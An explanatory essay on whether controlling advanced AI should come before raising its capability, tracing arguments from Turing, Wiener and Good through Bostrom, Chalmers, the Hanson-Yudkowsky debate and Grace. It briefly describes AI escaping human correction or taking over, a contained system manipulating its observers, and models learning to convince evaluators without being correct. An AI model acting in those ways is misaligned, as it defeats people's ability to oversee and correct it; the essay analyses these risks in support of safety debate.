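# Whether controlling advanced AI should come before making it more capable

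## What it means to put control before capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a computer program or reading an X-ray. This debate is about general-purpose systems, single programs that can do all of these tasks and many others. A few companies build the most capable ones, and each generation can do more than the last. Some researchers, executives and philosophers think the main task of the coming years is to keep these systems under human control, and that making them more capable matters less or can wait. Their opponents reply that delay would do harm, that rivals will not wait, that engineers learn to control systems by building them, or that the danger is smaller than it seems. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the same few words to mean different things.

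### The terms

*Capability* is what an AI system can do, regardless of what it is trying to do. An honest bakery assistant and a dishonest one may be equally able to bake, drive the van and work the till.

*Control* is people's ability to direct, limit, correct and stop AI systems. A baker has control over her assistant if she can tell him what to do, correct his mistakes and send him home. Control covers both containment and alignment. *Containment* means limits on what a system can do or reach that work regardless of its aims. For example, the baker locks the takings in a safe and keeps the key. *Alignment* means making a system try to do what its developers or users intend. A well-chosen, well-taught assistant leaves the money alone even when the safe is open.

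*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Chips that are training a stronger model cannot be used to test an existing one at the same time. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, and it loses that status when newer models surpass it.

Researchers use "control" in different senses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines it broadly as the ability to influence a system's behavior in a desired way and to halt it if necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses it more narrowly to mean monitoring a system after its developers have built it, and intervening. It treats alignment as separate work and places "sandboxing" (confining a system to a closed environment)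 mostly under design. So a laboratory that promises more control research may mean all of this work or only monitoring and intervention.

### Three claims under one slogan

"Control before capability" can mean at least three things:

- **Allocation:** more people, money and compute should go to control.
- **Sequence:** each step up in capability should wait until control is adequate for that step.
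- **Pacing:** developers should deliberately slow the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

For comparison, hiring more brake engineers at a car company is allocation. Banning the sale of a faster car until its brakes can stop it is sequence, and limiting increases in top speed to five kilometers an hour each year is pacing.

The Singapore document is allocation in nearly pure form. Its contributors, who came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei speaking for themselves, want faster public and private investment so that safety research keeps pace with commercially driven growth in capability. They do not ask anyone to slow down. (They also leave policy research out of their scope, so their silence is not a vote against slowing.)

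The best-known form of sequence is the "if-then commitment". A developer names a threshold in advance, such as the ability to give real help with a biological weapon, and states what safeguards it will apply if a model reaches it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks of this general type in 2025, though most such risk management was still voluntary. Pacing is the most contested of the three, and leading laboratories proposed versions of it themselves in 2026.

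Putting control before capability does not necessarily mean slowing down. If control keeps up, every step passes its test and capability grows at full speed. Slowing down also does not ensure that control comes first, because a developer who slows down but never tests anything can still run into danger later.

One can also consistently want far more effort on control and oppose any slowing of AI development. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject a race to human-level AI in *Against racing to AGI*, but they first give their opponents' reasons. Well-aligned advanced AI could cure diseases and raise living standards, and it is better to have these benefits sooner. Rivals may already be racing. Alignment research may also depend on frontier models, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may later need them as assistants. *The Checklist*, an older essay by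 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, similarly says that safety work at the company "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology." None of these arguments against slowing down is a reason to spend less on control.

### The argument, premise by premise

Stripped down, the case for giving control priority runs as follows.

1. Capability will advance anyway, through commercial pressure and perhaps through AI's own work.
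2. Control does not come with it.
3. A failure of control could be irreversible.
4. Extra effort on control would help.

Therefore more effort should go to control, and soon.

That conclusion is only about allocation. Anyone arguing for sequence or pacing must also claim that extra effort alone will not be enough in time, that developers are able to hold back, and that the safety gained by waiting is worth delaying the benefits for everyone else. Much of the disagreement is about these additional claims.

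**Capability will advance anyway.** Commercial pressure is clearly driving it. Bengio and colleagues report in the Singapore document that revenues from frontier models grew by over 400% in a year, and that AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed the gross domestic product of a top-30 national economy. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, could also speed progress. People who expect AI to hit a ceiling reject the premise. The *International AI Safety Report*, also by Bengio and colleagues, treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: a slowdown for lack of data or energy, steady progress, and dramatic acceleration. Advocates of a national race can object that, even if AI in general advances by itself, their own country will not extend its lead without deliberate effort.

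The word "anyway" is ambiguous. If it means "without help from people who worry about safety", the premise is a good reason for those people to work on control. If it means "whatever anyone does", pacing is futile, and anyone who wants pacing has to reject the premise. The safety report supports only the first meaning, since it says the choices of developers, governments and communities will shape how AI develops.

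**Making AI more capable does not automatically make it easier to control.** Bengio and colleagues describe two experiments in which AI systems were capable but did not do what was intended. In one, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate well, but it had learned the wrong goal. In the other, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones. These are small laboratory cases, so they don't establish how often this will happen in larger systems. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the report, made a broader claim in a statement quoted in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, saying that technology is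 advancing faster than people can put effective safeguards in place.

Most people who deny this premise think better models will bring better control, first as objects of study and then as researchers themselves. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) disputes the second hope on two grounds. It predicts no clear interval between the arrival of AI that can do expert research and the wide use of powerful AI agents, so nobody should count on AI having time to solve safety first. It also argues that safety will take several layers of defense and a lot of infrastructure, rather than a single brilliant idea that AI could discover. Control research may well depend on frontier models, but that would not show that making models more capable is enough to control them.

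**A failure could be irreversible.** *Loss of control* means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues explain that this would require systems with the abilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Some experts consider even human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior first. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. By July, the Singapore contributors were describing behavior that undermines control as an early warning and a major practical obstacle to safety testing. The tone shifted considerably in those five months, though evidence about today's models cannot settle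 what much stronger ones would do. The premise is only that a failure could be irreversible, so a critic has to argue that the chance is negligible, which is harder than arguing that it is small.

**Extra effort would help.** Optimists and pessimists can both deny this, because extra effort is mostly wasted if control is easy, and also wasted if control is too hard for present-day humans. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) writes that, as he understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, want a global pause first and then ways of enhancing human thinking, so that more able people can work on alignment. They favor restraint but have little faith in allocation, the reverse of the position that *The Checklist* suggests. In a later essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity,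 disagrees with those who would give up technical work in favor of restraint. He thinks the work is worth doing even if alignment turns out to be difficult.

More research also does little where developers do not use the methods they already have. Bengio and colleagues observe in the Singapore document that many recent AI incidents could have been prevented with methods that existed at the time.

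### The capability frontier and the safety range

Carlsmith offers a simple picture of capability and control in which AI systems are placed on a single scale of power. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its *safety range* extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer's task is to keep its frontier within its safety range.

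Developers can respond in three ways. They can extend the range by shaping what a system is motivated to do, which is close to alignment, or by restricting its options, which is close to containment. They can measure where the frontier and the limit of the range lie. They can also hold the frontier back, but this is needed only when the next step would move the frontier past the range and safety work cannot extend the range in time. A developer comfortably inside its range has no such reason to wait, and someone who thinks AI is safe by default may draw no limit at all.

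Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the frontier stands at 50 points and grows by 10 a year, while the safety range reaches 70 and grows by 6. The margin is 20 points and shrinks by 4 a year, so the frontier reaches the limit after five years, at 100. Changing the rates changes the date:

| Case | Frontier, points per year | Range, points per year | Margin gone after | Frontier at that point |
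|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 6 | 5 years | 100 |
| More effort on control | 10 | 8 | 10 years | 150 |
| Slower capability | 8 | 6 | 10 years | 130 |
| Slower capability, slower safety research | 8 | 4 | 5 years | 90 |

More effort on control and slower capability growth each add five years, but the extra effort does so without giving up any capability. If extra effort could raise the range's growth to 10 points a year, the margin would never shrink and nobody would need to slow down. The last row shows, in figures, the objection that safety research depends on frontier models. If each point cut from capability growth also cuts a point from the range's growth, slowing down adds no time. The time gained by slowing down therefore depends heavily on how much safety research relies on frontier models.

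Under a sequence rule, by contrast, the developer goes at full speed for five years, reaches 100, and from then on may advance only as fast as the range does, by 6 points a year. It reaches 130 in year ten, two years later than it would have without the rule. Without the rule, though, the frontier in year ten would be at 150 and the range at 130.

All this assumes that the developer knows where the limit is. If it overestimates its range by 10 points, it will stop after seven and a half years, two and a half years too late. Acceleration makes such mistakes more dangerous. Suppose that after year three, when the margin is down to 8 points, AI's own contribution doubles the frontier's growth but leaves the range's growth unchanged. The developer then reaches the limit in about seven months instead of two years.

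Carlsmith acknowledges that this picture is simplified. Real capability has many dimensions, so a system may be safe in one respect and far beyond the limit in another. Safety is also a matter of degree, and where the limit falls depends on whether a society will accept, say, a one-in-ten chance of failure or only one in a million. Insisting on near-certainty carries its own risk, as Carlsmith points out in the later essay, because other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, remain while developers wait. He prefers new tests at each level of capability, with a realistic way to pass them, to a single pause after which the race resumes as before.

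The picture also shows only one developer, but there are many. One company staying well inside its range does not stop a careless one from leaving its own.

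## The first arguments about self-improving machines and the value of delay, 1951 to 2014

The argument for putting control first is much older than the companies that now debate it. Muehlhauser (2012) begins a chronology of ideas about AI risk in 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler worried that intelligent machines would threaten humanity's existence and recommended giving up machine technology. Between 1951 and 2014, a small number of mathematicians, philosophers and economists turned this worry into arguments whose premises others could dispute. They had almost no evidence about thinking machines, and some of their forecasts failed, but they identified many of the considerations that people still weigh when they ask whether to go slowly, including several that favor going fast.

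### Machines too fast to correct

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion program, that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, as they do in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly study that quotes the passage, treats it as irony with a serious purpose, aimed at intellectuals who would fear for their jobs. The passage is hardly a worked-out forecast, since Turing did not explain how machines would get from sharper wits to actual power.

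Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings from the same year, in which Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. This is the simplest form of containment. Turing thought people would still feel "greatly humbled", but he did not ask whether they would know when to turn the power off.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put in, so that people can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that recorded past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of the board to match the games it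 had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it was clearly better than the man who had programmed it.

Wiener thought the danger came mainly from speed. A machine no cleverer than its operator could still escape correction by acting faster than he could, because he has to understand what it is doing before he can correct it, and that may take longer than the task itself. Wiener compared such operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they get no information from their limbs about their position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can switch it off at any time, but the unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

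Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He also held that people's understanding of their machines should advance in step with the machines' performance, which is close to what advocates of pacing now ask for. He called it "naive" to assume that using new powers faster is always better, but he proposed no way of slowing anything down.

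People can control processes that move faster than they do by setting limits beforehand. A fuse cuts the current before anyone could reach the switch, and a cap on inventory would have stopped the bottling line in Wiener's factory example. Speed defeats this kind of control only when nobody foresaw the failure. Wiener's example of a machine that decides when to launch a war is therefore harder to dismiss. Its programmers would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. A limit set in advance is little help when the programmers do not know that they have the rules wrong.

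Wiener also made a stronger claim, that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. His evidence was the clever Greek slave who must often have ended up running his Roman master's affairs. If the claim holds for machines, every gain in capability makes them harder to control. But the slave had interests of his own, and people disagree about whether a machine would have any.

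### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made self-improvement central to the argument. Turing's remark and Wiener's warning had not depended on it. Good gave an early version in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He argued that once somebody had a good enough machine, which might cost $100 million, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He said the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

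Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the reasoning more explicit. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still.
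5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

In a book chapter that Gizmodo published, the writer James Barrat rightly calls this passage "simple and elegant", but he is wrong to call it a "proof".

The first two steps are safe, since one is a definition and the other is obvious. The third is nearly as good. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then its best design should beat theirs, and theirs was the machine itself. (A better designer might only reach the same design sooner or more cheaply, which would be useful but not explosive.)

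The first weak step in the argument is the fourth, because the gains may shrink. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the second 110, the third 115 and the fourth 117.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine is better than its predecessor, yet none reaches 120. If each machine is instead 10 percent better than the last, the twenty-fifth successor scores more than 1,000. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his premises are compatible with both series.

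Good also passed quickly over the step from designing a machine to building it. Someone has to make the parts, supply the power and test the result, and this takes time however clever the designer is. He himself expected the right design for the first machine to come from "speculation, theory, and experiment", and intelligence alone may not speed up experiments very much.

Defining an ultraintelligent machine does not show that anyone can build the first one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if people could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. This was a guess, as was his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist within the twentieth century.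 Nobody built one by then, which is evidence that he underestimated the difficulty, but not much evidence about what would happen if somebody did build one.

### "Docile enough"

In his most famous sentence, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, as in New Statesman (2023). Good himself omitted it when he repeated the claim in his conclusions, although he had earlier called it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

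The machine has to be docile only for people to be able to stop inventing. A disobedient machine could also start an intelligence explosion, but people would then still have to invent a way to control it, while opposed by a machine that is better at inventing than they are.

Good's premises imply that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at working out how to control machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. But people would need to be able to rely on the machine before it had told them how to make it reliable, and its ability alone would not show that they could trust its advice.

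Even if the machine is willing to help, people still have to check its advice. If it is much cleverer than they are, they may not be able to tell a sound method of control from one that merely looks sound. The experiment described earlier, in which feedback made AI systems more convincing but no more correct, is a small example. People would also have to apply the method, and a developer in a hurry might not.

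A more hopeful reading of the condition is that one machine that stays docile for long enough could solve the problem for all its successors, so people would need to get control right only once, at a modest level of ability. The modern plan to have AI systems do alignment research rests on the same hope. Whether this would work depends largely on exactly how capable machines must be to help with the research, and whether they are still trustworthy at that level.

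Good's 1965 paper nevertheless opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building the machine early. He put its value at perhaps a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom an earlier writer had valued at no less than 100 billion pounds. In the same passage he admitted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be hugely negative. By 1998 he had changed his mind. New Statesman quotes an autobiographical note, written in the third person, in which Good suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He reasoned that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. His view of the people building the machines had become darker, though he cited nothing new about the machines themselves.

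In his 1959 lecture, Good also expected artificial brains to be of little use until they were close to a critical size, after which there would suddenly be a great many excellent ones. He therefore favored simulating intelligence on the ordinary computers of the day, because early progress there would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This is an argument for doing more capability work for the sake of safety. Modern versions of it concern what developers call an overhang, meaning unused hardware or know-how that accumulates and later allows a sudden jump.

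### Choosing the order of technologies

A few years after Good's change of heart, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed something short of a ban, which may still work if competition makes a ban hopeless. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough. A few illegal tons of an ozone-destroying chemical do limited harm, for example, but a single breach of a ban on a weapon that copies itself in the wild could end humanity. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently ruin its potential, so people cannot learn to handle such risks by trial and error.

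He thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. His policy, which he called *differential technological development*, was to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Under this policy, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defenses against nanotechnology should be in place before many powers can attack with it. He imagined nanotechnology as microscopic machines able to reproduce and eat the biosphere.

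In 2002 Nick Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up. He knew it was dangerous. A badly programmed superintelligence is fourth on his list of sudden catastrophes, which is roughly in order of probability, and his example is a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a math problem. But he reasoned that people would have to face that danger sooner or later, and that a superintelligence could help with other dangers by advising on policy and shortening the gap between nanotechnological weapons and the defenses against them. He thought superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, because developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

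Differential technological development does not by itself imply that AI should be slowed down, because someone who fears engineered pandemics much more than AI can use it to argue for speeding AI up. "Control before capability" applies the same idea within a single technology, with control as the protective part and capability as the dangerous part. The difficulty is that some advances improve both, and Bostrom noted in general terms that developments that help offense and defense equally are mostly neutral for security. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both easier to direct and more capable in practice, so the gain in control cannot come first.

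### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

Someone who can choose the order in which technologies are developed still needs to know how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) offered an answer, beginning with the case for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling those stars loses 10²³ possible lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay loses more than ten trillion lives.

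That figure is the cautious one, and the loss is much larger if minds could run on computers. He estimated that each star could then power 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain would need about 10¹⁷. The loss from delay would be about 10³⁸ lives a century, or very roughly 10²⁹ a second. To a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, bringing the advanced technology forward even slightly seems to matter more than almost anything else.

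Bostrom then turned the conclusion around. A delay loses a slice of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe loses all of it. Suppose the settled future would last T years and produce about the same value in each of them. A delay of *d* years costs *d* years' worth of value. Raising the chance of reaching that future by an amount *p* gains, on average, *p* × T years' worth. The two are equal when

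*d* = *p* × T.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and *p* is one percentage point, or 0.01, the break-even delay is 10 million years. Bostrom writes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. A more careful calculation counts the delay as a cost only if humanity survives, which allows a longer delay. If safety work raises the chance of success from 50 to 51 percent, the break-even delay is a little under 20 million years.

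On these assumptions, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it improves humanity's chances by as little as one in 100 million.

Something odd happens to the enormous figures in this comparison. The number of lives per second appears on both sides and cancels out, so a reader who finds 10²⁹ absurd has not yet found a reason to reject the conclusion. What does the work is the length of the future:

| Length of the future at stake | Delay worth one percentage point of risk |
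|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 100 years | 1 year |

Discounting shortens the future in a similar way. If a planner values each year's good 1 percent less than the previous year's, the endless future counts for about as much as 100 undiscounted years, and reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay. Bostrom was right that the lost potential would still be enormous with some discounting. But the delay that a given reduction in risk justifies is far more sensitive to discounting than the size of the loss is, and a government that discounts at ordinary rates would not accept as long a delay as he did.

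Bostrom compared the value of safety with the value of speed, but he did not show that delay makes anything safer. If a pause let a more careless developer take the lead and so raised the risk by one percentage point, the same calculation would make the pause as bad as 10 million years of waiting. His calculation makes it very important to estimate the effect on risk correctly, but it does not provide that estimate. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers usually apply the phrase to the loss of the whole future, although Bostrom coined it for what is lost through delay. The later usage obscures how much of his paper is about the appeal of speed.

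### The cost to people alive now

The strongest objection to this exchange rate comes from the final part of the same paper. Many people do not believe they owe anything to people who might never exist. Bostrom therefore considered a *person-affecting* version of utilitarianism, which counts only people who exist now or will come to exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, not because it prevents new ones. He estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of six billion people. That is terrible, but he placed it in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who holds this view would treat existential risk as one very important cause among several.

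He then considered the possibility that people now living might see the benefits, through medicine that stops aging. He thought it unreasonable to put the chance below 1 percent. If the benefits to them would be vast, they have reason both to avoid extinction and to hurry, since anyone who dies before the technology arrives misses it. A utilitarian who gives full weight to possible future people should always choose safety over speed. On the person-affecting view, which doesn't count the loss of people who would never exist, the risk of dying in a catastrophe has to be weighed against the risk of dying of old age.

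In a population of six billion, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 60 million expected deaths. In the early 2000s, more than 50 million people died each year. So if advanced AI would end death from aging and disease soon after it arrived, reducing the risk by one point would justify a delay of about one year, as in the bottom row of the table. The less likely AI is to end these deaths, the weaker the reason to hurry. Bostrom returned to the question of timing in 2026.

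Much of the later disagreement between people who want to pause and people who want to accelerate depends on which of these two sums they have in mind. The sums differ by a factor of ten million because they include different people, and neither is a mistake.

### One machine or a whole economy

The amount of preparation needed depends on whether people would have a chance to correct mistakes along the way. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's concern in Good's terms: machines that had made themselves smarter would find further ways to improve and quickly become much smarter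 than people.

In the debate, Yudkowsky argued that a few insights might take one project from modest ability to dominance over the rest of the world in weeks or even hours. People cannot redesign the brains evolution gave them, however much they learn, but an AI that rewrote its own program would be improving its ability to make further improvements. He compared the threshold for runaway improvement to the one in a nuclear pile, where a reaction dies away if each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one other on average, and keeps growing if it sets off slightly more. To show that a few insights could matter so much, he pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains differ fairly little in design from those of people, who can fly to the moon.

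Hanson started from the history of economic growth. Farming and then industry had each multiplied the world economy's growth rate, and he thought a third such leap was possible, perhaps to an economy that doubled within weeks or months instead of about every 15 years. But no single farm or factory had ever grown far faster than all the others, because ideas leaked, firms traded with one another, and progress came from many small improvements. He expected the same of intelligence, which he saw as mostly a huge stock of useful knowledge and tools that no team could build up faster than everyone else together.

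Both men could imagine very rapid change. Hanson used "gradual" to mean that the whole world moves more or less together, without one project leaping past the rest. They disagreed mainly about whether AI progress is lumpy, coming in a few big insights that one team can keep to itself, or comes in many small ones that spread.

Hanson's and Yudkowsky's evidence is less decisive than either made it sound. Humans may owe much of their lead over chimpanzees to language and the knowledge people share through it, which looks more like Hanson's mechanism than Yudkowsky's. But no firm in Hanson's history of growth could copy its best engineer a thousand times or redesign his mind. Later events partly support each of them. Several companies now build models of similar ability, as Hanson would have expected. But they did so largely with general learning methods and enormous amounts of computing power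 rather than by assembling many specialized pieces of knowledge, and that fits Yudkowsky's side better.

The two scenarios call for different kinds of caution. If one machine could overtake the world in a week, its makers have to get its aims right before they start it, and a year of preparation beforehand would help far more than any amount of vigilance afterwards. In Hanson's world, mistakes would be smaller and other parties would be strong enough to limit them, so law, contracts and competition would provide much of the control. He also doubted that people so far from the event could prepare for it usefully. But an economy that doubles every month would still leave human officials with Wiener's problem, because they might understand each change only after several more had happened.

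### Chalmers and the defeaters

Two years after the debate, the philosopher David Chalmers went back to Good's argument and tried to state it so that critics could see exactly what they had to deny. In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010) he distinguished three levels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as a human being, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

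1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

He was generous with the dates. "Before long" could mean centuries, and "soon after" could mean decades.

To support the second premise, he asked how people would make the first AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can increase that intelligence at will, and an exact copy of a human brain might be equally hard to improve. If people instead build AI with a method they can keep improving, such as programming or machine learning, the same method should eventually produce AI that exceeds the human level.

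Chalmers supported his third premise with an assumption that Good had left out, namely that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its makers can make one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on, the gains compound and intelligence can rise to any level. If the next gain is only 5 percent, and the one after that 2.5, intelligence levels off. The assumption turns the gap at Good's fourth step into a premise that somebody could test.

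A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create better ones. Chalmers listed disasters, lack of inclination and active prevention. He also discussed deeper obstacles, such as a ceiling on intelligence or diminishing returns. A machine might also become brilliant at designing machines but stay ordinary at the other things people care about. On balance, he thought motivational obstacles were more likely than limits on capacity to prevent an intelligence explosion.

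Chalmers's conclusion holds only if people do not choose to stop, and he named that choice as one of the most likely ways for it to fail. His argument therefore does not support the fatalism in Good's 1998 note, but it does not show that restraint is feasible either. One determined group may be enough to continue the series of increasingly intelligent machines, while stopping it requires everyone who could continue it to hold back.

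Chalmers also proposed containing early AI systems in a simulated world, with no access to ours, and watching how they behaved. But a sufficiently intelligent system that suspected it was being watched might influence its observers through what they saw. Letting no information out of the simulation would prevent this, but the observers would then learn nothing from it.

### Effort and resistance

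In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how fast the climb would be. He expressed the speed as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort a given improvement takes. At first the effort comes from people. Past a point that Bostrom called the *crossover*, most of it comes from the system itself. From then on, the system applies more effort as it becomes more intelligent, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises fast enough to compensate.

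Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Let the system start at an intelligence of 1, let its optimization power equal its intelligence, and let recalcitrance start at 10 in every case. The table gives the number of years each doubling takes:

| As intelligence doubles, recalcitrance ... | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| halves | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| stays the same | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
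| doubles | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| quadruples | 15 | 60 | 240 |

Only the first row is an explosion, in the sense that each doubling comes faster than the last. Intelligence in that row would become infinite after ten years, so the assumption must break down before then. In the third and fourth rows, the machine also keeps improving itself, but progress becomes very slow. Self-improvement alone therefore doesn't determine how fast intelligence grows.

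Bostrom thought recalcitrance would likely be low around the human level, partly because faster or more plentiful hardware might already be available by the time software was good enough to use it. He considered a takeoff lasting days or months more likely than one lasting decades. Critics can fairly reply that the formula is close to a definition, because one can choose a value of recalcitrance to fit any speed. The formula therefore can't be used to forecast anything until someone measures recalcitrance independently. Researchers tried to measure it with data on AI progress from 2023 onward.

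According to the formula, slowing down is easiest before the crossover, when developers supply most of the optimization power and can slow progress by holding back. After the crossover, machines do most of the work, and human restraint has little effect unless people can also restrain the system. Anyone who plans to pause only at that stage is therefore assuming that people will already have much of the control the pause was supposed to give them time to develop.

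### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's 2014 book also distinguishes two kinds of risk, which helps explain why sensible people can draw opposite conclusions about haste. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain situation and builds up the longer one stays there. Humanity faces a state risk from asteroids for as long as it cannot deflect them. A *step risk* comes from making a transition and ends when the transition is complete. His example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

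If the main dangers are state risks that advanced AI would remove, such as natural pandemics or a nuclear standoff, delay means living with them for longer. If the main danger is the step to superintelligence itself, delay matters only because of what people do with the extra time, which they can use to study the step and perhaps identify its specific hazards.

Both kinds of risk are present at once, so the best delay depends on their sizes. Suppose AI would end a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, but developing it today would carry a step risk of 10 percent, and each year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining step risk. The first year of waiting lowers the step risk by a full percentage point and adds about a tenth of a point of state risk. The reduction shrinks each year, and after about 22 years, waiting another year does more harm than good. With a state risk of 0.5 percent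 a year, the best delay is only seven or eight years.

The distinction also clarifies how Bostrom's own position changed. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence early because people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, which amounts to treating them as a step risk of fixed size. By 2014 he gave much more weight to the possibility that a later arrival would reduce the risk by leaving more time to work out how to control the machine. He still saw the benefit of having superintelligence before other dangerous technologies, and he still thought concern for people alive now favors speed.

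The distinction does not determine how quickly preparation lowers the step risk. The rate of one tenth a year in the example was an assumption. If nobody uses the extra years to prepare, or if useful preparation is impossible until more capable systems exist, the rate is zero and waiting only adds state risk.

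## Calls to pause and calls to accelerate, 2022 to 2024

Bostrom's calculations favor waiting only if someone can cause a delay, and for years most people who feared advanced AI assumed that nobody could. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argued that they had rejected the idea of a delay without examining it. Grace worked at AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI. She published the essay on 22 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

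### The habit of dismissing delay

Grace parodied the conversations around her. In her version, people worried about AI spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, then give up because it is too hard. When somebody suggests trying to stop the dangerous machine instead, they dismiss the idea as delusional because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

She objected to a double standard among people who put enormous effort into overcoming huge technical obstacles but treated the first political obstacle as final. She also thought they tended to treat any force, however small, as unlimited. They counted a delay as no delay if it could not last forever, and dismissed a regulation as worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects.

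Grace used "slowing down" to cover reducing the general pace of AI progress, moving people and money out of the riskiest work, and halting particular kinds of work until there was good reason to think them safe. She tentatively guessed that this was wise, but her main claim was that people should think about it.

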